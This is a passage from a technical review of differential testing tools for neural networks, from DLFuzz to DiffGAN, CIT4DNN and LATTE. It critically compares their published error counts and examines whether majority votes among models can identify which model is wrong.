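DeepXplore's search has four parts: an existing input as the seed, several models to compare, a gradient to follow and a term for neuron coverage. Later tools keep some of these parts and replace the others. These choices also affect what counts as an error, so the published error totals are rarely comparable.

### Comparing one network with itself

The second model is often the hardest part to supply, because a tester may have only one network for a task. *DLFuzz* gives this as the reason for a tool that needs no other network. DLFuzz compares a network's answer for an image with the same network's answer after a very small change. It still follows a gradient and rewards coverage, with the objective

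$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i(x) \;-\; c(x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j(x)$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the class that the network gave the original image, and $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the probabilities of the next $k$ most probable classes. The last sum is over the outputs of $m$ neurons that the tool is trying to activate. By default $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 10.

With ten classes and $k = 9$, the first two terms would equal $1 - 2c$, so raising them would only mean lowering $c$. With $k = 4$, the search also favours the classes that already have the highest probabilities after the network's top prediction.

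DLFuzz can choose neurons that earlier tests activated often, neurons that they rarely activated, neurons with the largest weights, or neurons close to the activation threshold. All four rules gave similar coverage, although the first two are opposites.

If an altered image raises coverage and stays close to the original, DLFuzz uses it as another seed. One original image can therefore yield several adversarial examples, whereas DeepXplore saves at most one disagreement per seed.

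The DLFuzz paper compares the two tools on DeepXplore's six digit and photograph classifiers, using 20 images for each. On average, DLFuzz produced 338.59% more adversarial examples with 89.82% smaller changes, and its neuron coverage was 2.86% higher.

The first figure is largely due to the difference in how the tools count inputs. For LeNet-1, DeepXplore produced 20 inputs from 20 seeds, the most it can save in one pass, while DLFuzz produced 47 by using the same images more than once. If the developers had counted successful seeds instead, DLFuzz could not have beaten DeepXplore on that network. The widest gap between the two tools was 89 inputs to 13.

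The tools also count different events, since DLFuzz can count a wrong answer that all three networks share and DeepXplore cannot.

DLFuzz makes smaller changes than DeepXplore because it limits how far an image may move from the original, and DeepXplore doesn't. DLFuzz's developers looked at all 366 of its adversarial examples and found none that had changed class. In Riccio and Tonella's study, however, people judged that only half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images kept their label.

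The coverage gain is hard to attribute to the search. DLFuzz updates its coverage record after every altered image, including those it doesn't save, and coverage tends to rise with the number of images.

DLFuzz took 20.11% less time per adversarial example than DeepXplore on average, but 59.42% more for ResNet50, where it had to choose among about 94,000 neurons. Its developers also added 114 adversarial images to the training data of the three digit classifiers and report accuracy gains of up to 1.8%. These classifiers already scored above 98% in DeepXplore's experiments, so a gain that large must have been measured on other test images or with less accurate copies of the networks.

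### More kinds of image change

Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, kept DeepXplore's whole scheme, including its three models, and added ways to alter an image. Their tool can shift, rotate, scale or blur the image, change its contrast, and overlay sun glare, rain, water drops or fog. As in the lighting rule, the gradient determines a single number, such as the angle of a rotation.

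This works well only if the number comes from the right derivative. For blurring, Gao and Han set the strength by multiplying the mean of the gradient by the step size. The mean shows whether brightening the image would raise the objective, but not whether blurring it would.

They also tried 49 combinations of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on digits and concluded that the search is fastest when the two are equal or close. Nearly all the average times in their table lie between 311 and 365 milliseconds, so the choice matters little. The experiment does not confirm Pei and colleagues' finding that the search is fastest with the smallest $\lambda_2$.

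Gao and Han then used the search to produce training data. They trained LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 on 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs and took seeds from the test set. The tool covered parts of each sign with a rectangle or with black and white dots until the networks disagreed. It also kept seeds on which they disagreed from the start. Retraining, unlike the search, required labels. Gao and Han reused the labels from the test set rather than labelling the results by majority vote, which they had found was not always correct.

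| Network | Accuracy on ordinary test images | On altered images before retraining | On altered images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 88.6% | 23.8% | 85.5% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.7% | 58.6% | 90.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 91.8% | 57.1% | 90.4% |

The paper reports these gains as relative increases of 259.2%, 53.6% and 58.3%. The starting values are low partly because the tool had selected images on which at least one network was wrong. Gao and Han also appear to have measured the gains on the altered images they had added to the training set, in which case the networks may have memorized them. Adding equal numbers of unchanged or randomly altered images helped only slightly, but neither set contained the images used for the measurement. A fair test would have kept some of the altered images out of the training set.

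*DCT* (differential combination testing), by Wang, Ge and colleagues, also compares several models but does not use gradients. It starts from unlabelled images on which all the models agree, then applies a random sequence of up to five changes chosen from translation, scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness and blur. It still uses neuron coverage as a guide, so a tester needs to read the networks' internal activations.

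The next table shows the range of error counts across three digit classifiers and three photograph classifiers, along with the running times. The DCT poster does not give a unit for the times.

| Method | Errors per digit network | Time, digits | Errors per photograph network | Time, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two changes | 230–348 | 2.18 | 870–1,017 | 270.8 |
| Three changes | 541–695 | 5.5 | 1,127–1,370 | 361.7 |
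| Four changes | 741–1,073 | 10.8 | 1,616–2,035 | 509.2 |
| Five changes | 1,078–1,476 | 21.9 | 2,303–2,716 | 720.4 |
| DeepXplore | – | 36.7 | – | 943.71 |

DCT took less time than DeepXplore in every case. It was about 17 times as fast on digits with two changes, and about 1.3 times as fast on photographs with five changes. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many disagreements DeepXplore found in its longer runs, so the times do not show which tool finds more per minute. Coverage was about the same for both.

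The error counts rise with every added change, but so does the risk that the image becomes unreadable. People may not recognize a digit after the tool has rotated, shrunk, shifted, darkened and blurred it. Wang and colleagues call the images valid but do not report having people check them.

### When a rival runs the comparison

In *CAGFuzz*, Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019) report a much worse result for DeepXplore. Their own tool tests one network at a time and uses an image generator instead of the gradient. They split a dataset in half and train a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate images from one half to the style of the other and back. CAGFuzz sends each seed through both generators and keeps the returned image, which differs only slightly from the seed.

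A separate network, VGG-19, then turns the seed and the new image into vectors of 4,096 numbers each. CAGFuzz accepts the new image if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), and uses it as a new seed if it also raises neuron coverage.

For the comparison, Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 correctly classified test images from each of three datasets. They used each tool to produce 2,000 altered images per dataset and counted the networks' wrong answers.

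| Data | FGSM | DeepHunter's changes | DeepXplore | CAGFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 162 | 670 | 34 | 894 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 69 | 193 | 20 | 284 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 278 | 456 | 18 | 720 |
| Total | 509 | 1,319 | 72 | 1,898 |

FGSM is a standard adversarial attack that takes one step along a gradient. DeepHunter is another testing tool. It had no public version, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own versions of its eight image changes. The DeepHunter column therefore shows results for their versions, not for the original tool.

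DeepXplore's 72 errors from 6,000 images are hard to reconcile with how it works. If the 2,000 digit images had been saved because the three networks under test disagreed on them, those networks would have made at least 2,000 mistakes in total, not 34. Zhang and colleagues may have included images from unfinished searches, or tested the images on a network that rarely differed from the others. They do not report the image rule, step size or number of steps they used for DeepXplore.

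They suggest that DeepXplore did badly because it doesn't constrain the images it generates. But it does have constraints, such as the lighting rule, and tighter ones would normally make errors harder to find.

Other teams reported much better results for DeepXplore on the same designs of digit network. It found 34 errors from 2,000 digits here, but it succeeded on all 20 seeds for LeNet-1 in DLFuzz's comparison and on 70% to 80% of seeds in the re-run by Matos Júnior and colleagues. The conditions of each experiment evidently matter more than any fixed property of the tool. Developers who test a rival also know their own tool better, and they tend to tune it more carefully and choose a measure that suits it. A neutral comparison would give each tool the same seeds and time, then have people label every result.

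The comparison adds to the evidence against neuron coverage. DeepXplore reached higher coverage than CAGFuzz on LeNet-1 (57.69% against 46.15%) and LeNet-4 (81.89% against 79.31%), yet it produced far fewer errors on digits.

### Comparing two versions of a network

DRFuzz (2023) compares an old and a new version of the same network. It searches for regression faults, inputs that the old version handles correctly and the new one doesn't.

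Overall accuracy can hide such faults. Suppose the old version makes 150 mistakes on 10,000 test images and the new one makes 100. The update may have fixed 100 of the old mistakes and introduced 50 new ones. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, a later article on the same problem, points out that a "new and improved" model can make errors that the old one did not.

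DRFuzz repeatedly alters seeds with a set of mutation rules. It chooses the rules by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random procedure in which each choice depends on the one before, and favours rules likely to trigger regression faults. A diversity criterion steers the search towards different kinds of faulty behaviour. DRFuzz also keeps the altered images realistic with a generative adversarial network, which has one part that makes images and another that learns to tell them from real ones.

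Searching by mutation suits this task because two versions of a network may be nearly identical, and DeepXplore's gradient search works poorly on such pairs. A mutation rule can make a large change to an input without a gradient.

Unlike a plain disagreement, a regression fault also identifies which model is wrong. However, the tester needs the correct answer for the seed and must trust that this answer still holds for the altered image.

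### Speech recognizers

Written text can also provide the correct answer without manual labelling. *CrossASR* (Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues, 2020) uses it to test speech recognizers, programs that turn recorded speech into text.

1. Take a batch of written sentences and convert each to audio with a speech synthesizer.
2. Play the audio to several recognizers and compare each transcript with the original sentence.
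3. If at least one recognizer is right, record a failure for every recognizer that is wrong.
4. If all of them are wrong, set the sentence aside as indeterminable, because the synthesizer may have garbled it.
5. Train a classifier on the results so far and use it to choose sentences likely to cause failures in the next batch.

CrossASR needs neither gradients nor neuron coverage, so it can also test commercial recognizers available only over the internet. The sentence already supplies the correct answer, so CrossASR uses the other recognizers for a different purpose, to show that the audio is intelligible.

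Asyrofi and colleagues ran the tool on 20,000 English sentences from the European Parliament with four recognizers. It recorded 13,572 failures with Google's synthesizer, 13,071 with ResponsiveVoice, 5,911 with Festival and 1,064 with Espeak. A bad synthesizer can lower the count, because a sentence that no recognizer transcribes correctly is classed as indeterminable rather than as a failure. Of the failures with Google's synthesizer, 4,795 were for Wit, 4,036 for DeepSpeech, 2,539 for DeepSpeech2 and 2,202 for wav2letter++. The team listened to a random sample of failures and found that 96.96% were genuine, meaning that people could understand the audio.

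The counts also depend on which recognizers take part. A follow-up, *CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021), added a fifth recognizer, Wav2Vec2, to five-hour runs.

| Recognizer under test | Failures with four recognizers | Failures with five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 319 | 399 |
| DeepSpeech2 | 217 | 303 |
| wav2letter++ | 420 | 508 |
| Wit | 978 | 1,058 |

Each of the first four recognizers gained between 80 and 88 failures, though none had gotten worse. This is probably because Wav2Vec2 correctly transcribed about 80 sentences that all the others had gotten wrong. Those sentences had been indeterminable, and each now counted as a failure for all four. Errors that every recognizer makes are still not counted.

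The classifier that chooses sentences raised the number of failures the tool found with five recognizers from 1,574 to between 2,334 and 2,577, depending on the language model used. *ASDF* (2023) criticizes the tool for needing a large supply of sentences and for reporting only the number of failures. The paper's own tool makes several new test sentences from one text, building on errors that the recognizers have already made.

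A more serious doubt is that recognizers that fail on synthetic speech may not fail on human speech. Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech*, tested five recognizers on synthetic speech and on recordings of people reading the same sentences. They call a failure a false alarm if the recognizer gets the human recording right and at least one other recognizer also fails on the synthetic version. False alarms made up 12.71% of failures for Vosk, 20.79% for DeepSpeech and 34.16% for Wav2Vec2.

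These rates are compatible with the 96.96% that Asyrofi and colleagues found, because they checked only whether people could understand the audio. A synthetic voice can be clear to a listener and still differ from the human speech the recognizers were trained on. Up to a third of the reported failures may therefore not matter for a product that transcribes only human speech, but a recognizer that has to transcribe synthetic voices would need to handle them.

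## Follow-up tools that search an image generator

Tools that alter existing images can only find disagreements close to those images. Another group of tools searches the latent space of an image generator. The tool chooses a code $z$ from that space, the generator $G$ turns it into an image $G(z)$, and the tool runs the compared models on that image. Changing one number in the code can slant a whole digit or thicken all its strokes, which would otherwise require changing many pixels.

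These tools try many codes and keep those that cause a disagreement, so they need only the models' outputs and work even when the weights are secret. A tester with the weights could follow a gradient back through the generator to the code, but none of the tools described here does so.

### From pixels to codes

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) describe an early tool of this kind in *SINVAD*. The tool encodes an image with a variational autoencoder, changes the encoding and decodes the result. They argue that DeepXplore alters images in ways that are unlikely to occur in practice, so a developer can't tell how to fix a fault the images reveal or whether it matters.

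Kang and colleagues compared the two search spaces by running the same simple search in each. It changed one number at a time by a random amount and kept the change if the image's surprise score moved closer to a target. One search changed the pixels of a 28 by 28 image, and the other changed a code of 400 numbers. In the pair of images they show, both searches got about equally close to the target, but the image from the pixel search has no overall structure, while the one from the code search looks like a digit. A code of 400 numbers is not much shorter than a list of 784 pixels, so the benefit probably comes from the decoder, which has learned to draw digits.

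SINVAD can also use a genetic algorithm to search for disagreements between two networks. A later article on the tool, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, says the autoencoder's images closely match what people consider realistic. The judgments Riccio and Tonella collected support this for digits, but much less for photographs.

### DiffGAN's genetic search

*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for choosing between two models of similar accuracy. The tool uses the generator from a generative adversarial network. They assume the tester cannot access the models' training data, so they train the generator on the test set and on rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred, brightened, and darkened copies of its images. They use the same generator for every pair of models for a given dataset.

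The search starts with 100 random codes of 100 numbers each and repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Combine pairs of codes to make new ones. Each number in a new code is a weighted mix of the two parents' numbers.
2. Add small random changes to some of the codes.
3. Generate an image from each code, run both models on it, and save it if they disagree.
4. Score the codes and keep the best for the next round.

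Two scores, called fitness functions, guide the selection. The first measures how far apart the models' outputs are. If $Y_1(i)$ and $Y_2(i)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to class $i$, then

$$\text{Divergence}(z) = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(Y_1(i) - Y_2(i)\big)^2} \;+\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the models' answers differ} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The distance alone can score an agreement higher than a disagreement. Suppose one model gives "3" and "8" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Both models answer "3", but the distance is 0.49. On another image, one model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The answers differ, but the distance is only 0.28. Adding 1 for the disagreement raises the second image's score to 1.28. Every disagreement then scores higher than every agreement, because the distance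 is always below 1 when two models give the same answer.

The second score rewards images unlike those already found. The tool groups the saved disagreements into clusters, picks a representative image from each, and computes

$$\text{Diversity}(z) = \min_i\, \text{CosineDistance}\big(G(z),\, r_i\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the representative of cluster $i$. Cosine distance compares the patterns of two images and ignores their overall strength, so a copy with every pixel value halved would score 0. A digit moved a few pixels to the side would count as new, even if it exposed the same fault.

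DeepXplore adds the scores for its two aims together, using a fixed weight. DiffGAN instead uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps the scores separate. The algorithm gives priority to a code if no other code beats it on one score and at least matches it on the other. The surviving codes can therefore include some that make the models differ widely and others that produce unusual images.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also ran the search with each score alone. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers, an hour's search produced 109,146 disagreements with divergence alone, 14,538 with diversity alone and 80,700 with both. Adding diversity to divergence reduced the number of disagreements by 26% but more than tripled a separate measure of variety, the volume spanned by the images' features in a VGG-16 network. A second pair gave similar results. This is better evidence than DeepXplore gives for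 its coverage term, because the variety measure compares the generated images with each other rather than with their seeds. However, the measure does not show whether more varied images reveal a wider variety of faults.

### DiffGAN and DRFuzz compared

The main experiment used four pairs of digit classifiers and four pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The networks in each pair differed in architecture, training data, training algorithm or settings such as the learning rate, and their accuracies differed by 0.24 to 3.68 percentage points. The comparison tool was DRFuzz, which alters seed images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues changed it to save any input on which the networks disagreed, not only those that revealed faults introduced by an update.

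The next table shows the average number of disagreements in three two-hour runs and the share of a sample that people judged valid. The third column gives the number of disagreements among the 10,000 ordinary test images.

| Data | Main difference | Test set | DRFuzz | DiffGAN | Valid, DRFuzz | Valid, DiffGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Architecture | 82 | 2,892 | 7,494 | 82% | 91% |
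| Digits | Training data | 95 | 3,134 | 5,965 | 79% | 80% |
| Digits | Training algorithm | 268 | 7,340 | 11,779 | 81% | 90% |
| Digits | Settings | 112 | 2,378 | 8,058 | 75% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | Architecture | 1,993 | 42,541 | 155,144 | 67% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training data | 618 | 13,715 | 109,001 | 58% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training algorithm | 959 | 18,240 | 124,562 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Settings | 1,750 | 45,699 | 141,329 | – | – |

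Aghababaeyan and colleagues summarize the difference as four times as many disagreements on average. In these two-hour runs, the ratio ranges from 1.6 for one pair of digit classifiers to 7.9 for one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers. DRFuzz's developers had not designed it for this task. The comparison also depends on how fast each program runs, since both had equal time rather than an equal number of images.

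Three people judged between 364 and 384 images for each tool and pair, and a majority vote decided whether each image was valid. DiffGAN's images were valid more often in all six comparisons, but for the second digit pair the difference was only one percentage point. The paper reports a p-value of 0.000001 for the overall difference, computed from 4,000 random resamples of the judgements for each tool. Drawing more resamples can make such a p-value smaller, so the percentages are more informative.

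The paper's estimated totals of valid images are also doubtful. For the first digit pair, it gives 8,292 valid DiffGAN images per run, more than the 7,494 disagreements, valid or not, that the tool found on average. Multiplying the shares of valid images by the averages in the table gives about 6,800 for DiffGAN and 2,400 for DRFuzz, so DiffGAN is still clearly ahead.

DiffGAN's images were also more varied in all 24 comparisons by the VGG-16 measure. A second measure, the entropy of the pixel values, gave the same result, but it is weaker evidence of variety because random noise would also score highly.

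Between 9% and 29% of DiffGAN's sampled images were invalid, even though the tool filters its results. It rejects images that the generative adversarial network's discriminator classifies as fake, and images whose structural similarity to the closest real image is below 40%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after labelling 1,000 generated images by hand.

### Covering combinations of latent factors

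CIT4DNN, described by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, spreads test images systematically over the latent space instead of searching for disagreements. The researchers then counted how many of the images made two models disagree. Swaroopa Dola had earlier led the study that used an autoencoder to detect invalid tests.

The method comes from combinatorial testing of ordinary software, where faults often depend on a few settings occurring together. Suppose a generator of handwritten zeros has a code of two numbers, one for slant and one for stroke thickness, and the tester divides each number's range into ten intervals. Ten images are enough to cover every slant interval and every thickness interval once, but covering every combination of the two takes 100.

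The digit generator uses nine numbers, each divided into 20 equally probable intervals, which gives $20^9$, or about 512 billion, combinations. CIT4DNN covers only combinations of intervals for three numbers at a time. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine numbers and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, or 672,000 in all. Each image covers 84 of these, so 14,658 images were enough to cover all the feasible ones.

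The tester can also ask for rare images. The autoencoder's training makes typical codes resemble draws from a normal distribution, so most lie at a similar distance from the centre of the latent space. Codes much farther out or closer in are rare. CIT4DNN restricts the codes to a chosen range of distances and uses a constraint solver to move any code that falls outside it. For the rarest digits, CIT4DNN covered all the combinations in 74 seconds, while an hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion codes and covered 88% of them.

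Two classifiers disagree if they name different classes. For steering angles, Dola and colleagues count a disagreement when the angles have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the range of outputs in the test set. The papers on DeepXplore give no such rule. The next table compares images from the most typical 99% of codes with images from codes so rare that about one in 10,000 random draws would produce one.

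| Data | Typical codes | Rare codes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Driving simulator (Udacity) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults are more frequent among rarer inputs. The increase is large for digits, but there is none for driving. Some of the increase may come from badly drawn images, because they checked realism only for typical codes. They expect codes too far from the centre to produce images unlike the training data, but did not measure where this begins.

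They also compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, using typical codes. On digits, SINVAD found 842 disagreements in five hours and CIT4DNN found 671 in a single pass. A second CIT4DNN pass, with the columns of its combination table rearranged, brought its total to 1,339 in 50 seconds. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) argues that CIT4DNN's images may not expose a model's weaknesses because it targets rare inputs instead. The driving result is consistent with this objection, but the digit result shows that rare inputs can expose weaknesses.

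### LATTE's steps towards other classes

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* describes LATTE, a tool that again starts from seed images but changes their latent codes instead of their pixels. It compares two models as follows.

1. Choose a seed on which the models agree and encode it.
2. Choose an image from another class, called an anchor, and encode that too.
3. Move the seed's code part of the way towards the anchor's code.
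4. Quantize the result, which means replacing it with the nearest entries in a fixed codebook.
5. Decode it into an image and run both models on it.

A number from 1 to 10, the exploration degree $E$, controls the third step:

$$z' = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,\big(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}}\big)$$

The default value of $E$ is 3. If each code were a single number, with the seed at 2 and the anchor at 6, the new code would be 3.2. With a codebook containing 2, 3 and 5, quantization would change this to 3. With $E$ at 1, the new code would be 2.4, which quantization would change back to 2, so the decoder would redraw the seed. Quantization ensures that the decoder receives only entries it learned in training. LATTE's codebook has 512 entries.

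LATTE makes one image per pair of seed and anchor and doesn't use the models' outputs to improve it, so a computer can generate thousands of images in one batch. The next table shows the average number of disagreements per 10,000 images over ten runs.

| Data | LATTE | CIT4DNN | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 2,756 | 718 | 264 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 4,726 | 2,696 | 676 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4,991 | 2,463 | 738 |

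SINVAD's figures are very low. Based on the networks' error rates, the two models could disagree on up to 229 of 10,000 ordinary test images for digits, 1,418 for clothing and 826 for house numbers. For clothing and house numbers, SINVAD may have done no better than the unaltered test set. LATTE's developers also report that SINVAD needed only 11 to 14 seconds for each set of 10,000 images, whereas Dola and colleagues let it search for five hours, so the two teams evidently ran it differently.

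CIT4DNN's figures for clothing and house numbers almost exactly match the rates that Dola and colleagues published for their rarest codes, but its figure for digits does not. The corresponding published rate for digits would give about 1,957 disagreements per 10,000 images, not 718. If 1,957 is the right figure for comparison, LATTE's advantage on digits falls from 3.8 times to 1.4 times. Matthew Dwyer helped to develop both tools, so unfamiliarity with CIT4DNN is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

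The developers also counted the distinct pairs of conflicting answers, such as "3" and "8". Ten classes give 45 possible pairs. LATTE produced more distinct pairs than the other tools on all three datasets, even when every tool contributed the same number of disagreements. SINVAD's disagreements were concentrated in a few pairs. But LATTE draws its anchors evenly from all the other classes, which by itself should spread the disagreements over many pairs.

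### How far the images move

The number of disagreements LATTE finds depends heavily on $E$. Raising $E$ from 1 to 5 produces more disagreements but also moves the images further from their seeds. The developers call this movement semantic drift and measured it with DINOv2, a vision network that turns each image into a list of features. They chose $E = 3$ because disagreements become more frequent up to that value without much drift.

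The LATTE paper compares LATTE's drift with that of other tools only for tests of single models. On digits, drift averaged 0.112 for LATTE and 0.135 for SINVAD. For pairs of models, the paper plots LATTE's drift but does not compare it with SINVAD's or CIT4DNN's, on the grounds that a disagreement between two models does not depend on the seed. This is true by definition, but without the comparison it is unclear whether LATTE's extra disagreements come from clear images or from ambiguous ones, such as an image three tenths of the way from a "3" to an "8", which may have no single correct label.

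The house-number results make this a serious concern, because two networks that are each about 96% accurate on real photographs disagreed on half of LATTE's images. Either the tool is very good at finding the networks' weaknesses, or many of its images lie between two classes. The developers show examples that look plausible, but they did not have people label the images, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

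### Limits of the generator

A tool of this kind can find a model's faults only on images that its generator can produce. If the training images contain no white trailer against a bright sky, the generator is unlikely to produce one. It may combine features from its training images in new ways, such as an unusual slant with an unusual thickness, but a tester can't rely on it to produce objects or conditions missing from those images.

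Image generators can fail to produce even familiar images. To choose between autoencoders, Dola and colleagues drew random images from each one and measured the share of real test images that had a close match among the generated images, judged by the features of a VGG-16 network. For the autoencoders they chose, the share was 75% for digits and 77% for house numbers, but only 27% for driving scenes. Generative adversarial networks have a related weakness called mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing a few kinds of image. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to prevent it with varied training images and careful tuning.

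The generator can also introduce faults. In Dola and colleagues' experiment, the two digit networks disagreed on 5.2% of images from typical codes, although their error rates allow disagreement on at most 2.4% of real test digits. CIT4DNN does not aim at disagreements, so the excess must come from differences between generated and real digits. Some of the generated digits may be unusual combinations worth testing, and others may be poorly drawn. Guo and colleagues also list the validity of images made in latent space as a common problem. A simple check would be to encode and decode the seeds without moving their codes, then count how often the models disagree on the copies. LATTE's developers report results for $E$ from 1 to 5 but not for 0.

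Most of the networks in these comparisons are small. CIT4DNN's digit networks have 69,362 and 107,786 weights, and its clothing and house-number networks have between 1.2 and 3.3 million. One steering network has 104.9 million, but it was trained on only 9,800 images. DiffGAN's largest classifiers, which classify digits, have 24.7 million weights. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left larger datasets such as ImageNet to future work, partly because people would struggle to label generated images reliably with so many similar classes.

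LATTE's developers used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but they tested VGG-19 and ResNet50 separately and did not compare them. Both designs are about a decade old and scored below 77% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. None of the papers on SINVAD, DiffGAN, CIT4DNN and LATTE reports a search for disagreements between large current vision models. The tools need only the models' outputs, so model size is no obstacle in principle. A tester would mainly need a generator that can produce the varied scenes such models handle, and people to check the results.

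## Which model is wrong when models disagree

When two models give different labels to an image that has exactly one correct label, at least one model is wrong, and both may be wrong if there are more than two classes. The disagreement alone does not show which model erred.

With more than two models, a tester can work out a minimum number of errors. Only one answer is correct, so every model that gave a different answer is wrong. If three models answer "3", "3" and "8", at least one of them is wrong, and if they answer "3", "5" and "8", at least two are. In general, the number of errors is at least the number of models minus the size of the largest group that agrees.

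When two models disagree on an image, at least one of them is wrong, so counting disagreements over a set of unlabelled images gives a minimum for their combined errors. Two models that disagree on 10% of the images make at least ten errors between them for every 100 images, so the worse model has an error rate of at least 5%. The true rates may be much higher, because the models don't disagree when they both make the same error.

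### Inputs without a single right answer

Deciding which model is wrong assumes that the image has one correct label, and some generated images do not. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had people judge images of digits, and classed an image as invalid if it showed no digit, two digits, or an even blend of two. A search for disagreements is likely to find such blends, because a well-trained network's boundary between "5" and "1" should lie roughly where people begin to hesitate. Many images between two networks' boundaries will therefore be hard for people too.

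Class probabilities can help show whether either model is wrong. Suppose people are evenly split over whether an image shows a "5" or a "1". If one network gives "5" a probability of 0.51 and another gives "1" a probability of 0.51, their answers differ, but both outputs are reasonable. If each gives its own answer a probability of 0.99, both are overconfident, a fault that a vote on the label could not settle.

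Two models can disagree on an image without either having misread it. A photograph of a dog with a ball may have two correct labels, and a digit classifier has no correct label for a picture of a car.

With a continuous output, such as a steering angle, a small difference between two networks doesn't prove that either is wrong. Suppose any angle within $t$ degrees of the ideal one is acceptable. If one network steers $t$ degrees left of the ideal and another steers $t$ degrees right of it, both are acceptable. Only a gap of more than $2t$ degrees proves that at least one is wrong. Even this rule fails if the car could safely pass an obstacle on either side, because there are then two ideal angles.

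Three steering networks will rarely agree on an exact angle, so the median, or middle value, is a natural substitute for a majority vote. If at least two of the three angles are within the tolerance of the correct angle, the median is too.

### A majority made by the search

With three or more classifiers, a tester can take a majority vote, treating the answer most of them give as correct. Pei and colleagues suggest using this vote to label the images that DeepXplore generates. They assume that the majority is more likely to be right.

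For an ordinary photograph, a majority vote is evidence of which network is wrong, because nobody steered the networks towards their answers. But DeepXplore picks one network at random and searches for an image that moves its prediction away from the seed's class while keeping the others' predictions on it, so the random choice determines which network should end up in the minority. The search succeeded on nearly every seed for each of the three photograph classifiers, so each would be outvoted almost equally often.

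The vote may still correctly identify which network is wrong in each case. A classifier that changes its answer when a picture gets darker has made an error if the picture still clearly shows the same object. But the evidence for that error comes from the seed, because the other two networks normally keep the answer they gave it. The voted label is therefore usually the seed's label, which is right if the networks classified the seed correctly and the change to the image preserved the label.

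Both conditions can fail. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people found that 92% of the valid digits made with DeepXplore's rules kept their seed's label. If the networks had also classified 99% of the seeds correctly, and the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the voted label would be right for about 91% of these digits. For house numbers, where only 79% of the valid images kept their seed's label, the voted label could be right for at most about 79%.

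The search can also produce the opposite split. A change in brightness may cause the two networks whose answers were meant to stay the same to switch to the same new answer, while the network whose answer was meant to change keeps the old one. The objective penalizes this outcome but does not rule it out. The algorithm still saves the image, and if the correct label has not changed, the vote marks the only correct network as wrong.

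### Three models with independent errors

A simple calculation shows how reliable a vote could be without these complications. Let three models each be right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $e = 1 - p$, independently of one another. Let $a$ be the probability that two wrong models give the same answer. A split of two against one can then arise in two main ways:

$$\text{two right, one wrong: } 3p^2e \qquad\qquad \text{one right, two wrong and agreeing: } 3pe^2a$$

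Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the share of these splits in which the lone dissenter is wrong:

$$\frac{3p^2e}{3p^2e + 3pe^2a} = \frac{p}{p + ae}$$

If wrong models agree half the time, the dissenter is wrong in about 99.5% of splits when each model is 99% accurate, but in only 75% when each is 60% accurate. If wrong models always agree, $a$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $p$. At 60% accuracy, the vote is then right in 60% of splits, which is no better than using one model.

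The formula leaves out splits in which all three models are wrong but two of them agree. These are negligible at 99% accuracy but not at 60%. The next table includes them, assuming that each wrong model picks at random between two wrong answers. The last column shows the result if wrong models always agree instead.

| Accuracy of each model | Dissenter wrong | Majority right | Majority right if wrong models always agree |
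|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 69.2% | 60% |
| 40% | 67.6% | 43.2% | 40% |

The difference between blaming the dissenter and trusting the majority matters when accuracy is low. If three models are each 40% accurate, a tester who blames the dissenter is right about two-thirds of the time, but a tester who uses the majority's label is wrong more than half the time.

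This calculation should use the models' accuracy on altered images of the kind the search produces, including images on which the models agree. Their accuracy on an ordinary test set is likely to be too high. Using only the saved images would give too low a figure, because the search keeps only images on which the models disagree. If each saved image has a single correct label, at least one of the three models is wrong on it, so their average accuracy on these images cannot exceed two thirds.

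It is also doubtful that the models' errors are independent, since models trained on the same data may misclassify the same images. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot find a mistake that every network makes, and they consider such mistakes unlikely but give no figure. A majority vote among three networks fails even when only two of them make the same mistake.

### Retraining on voted labels

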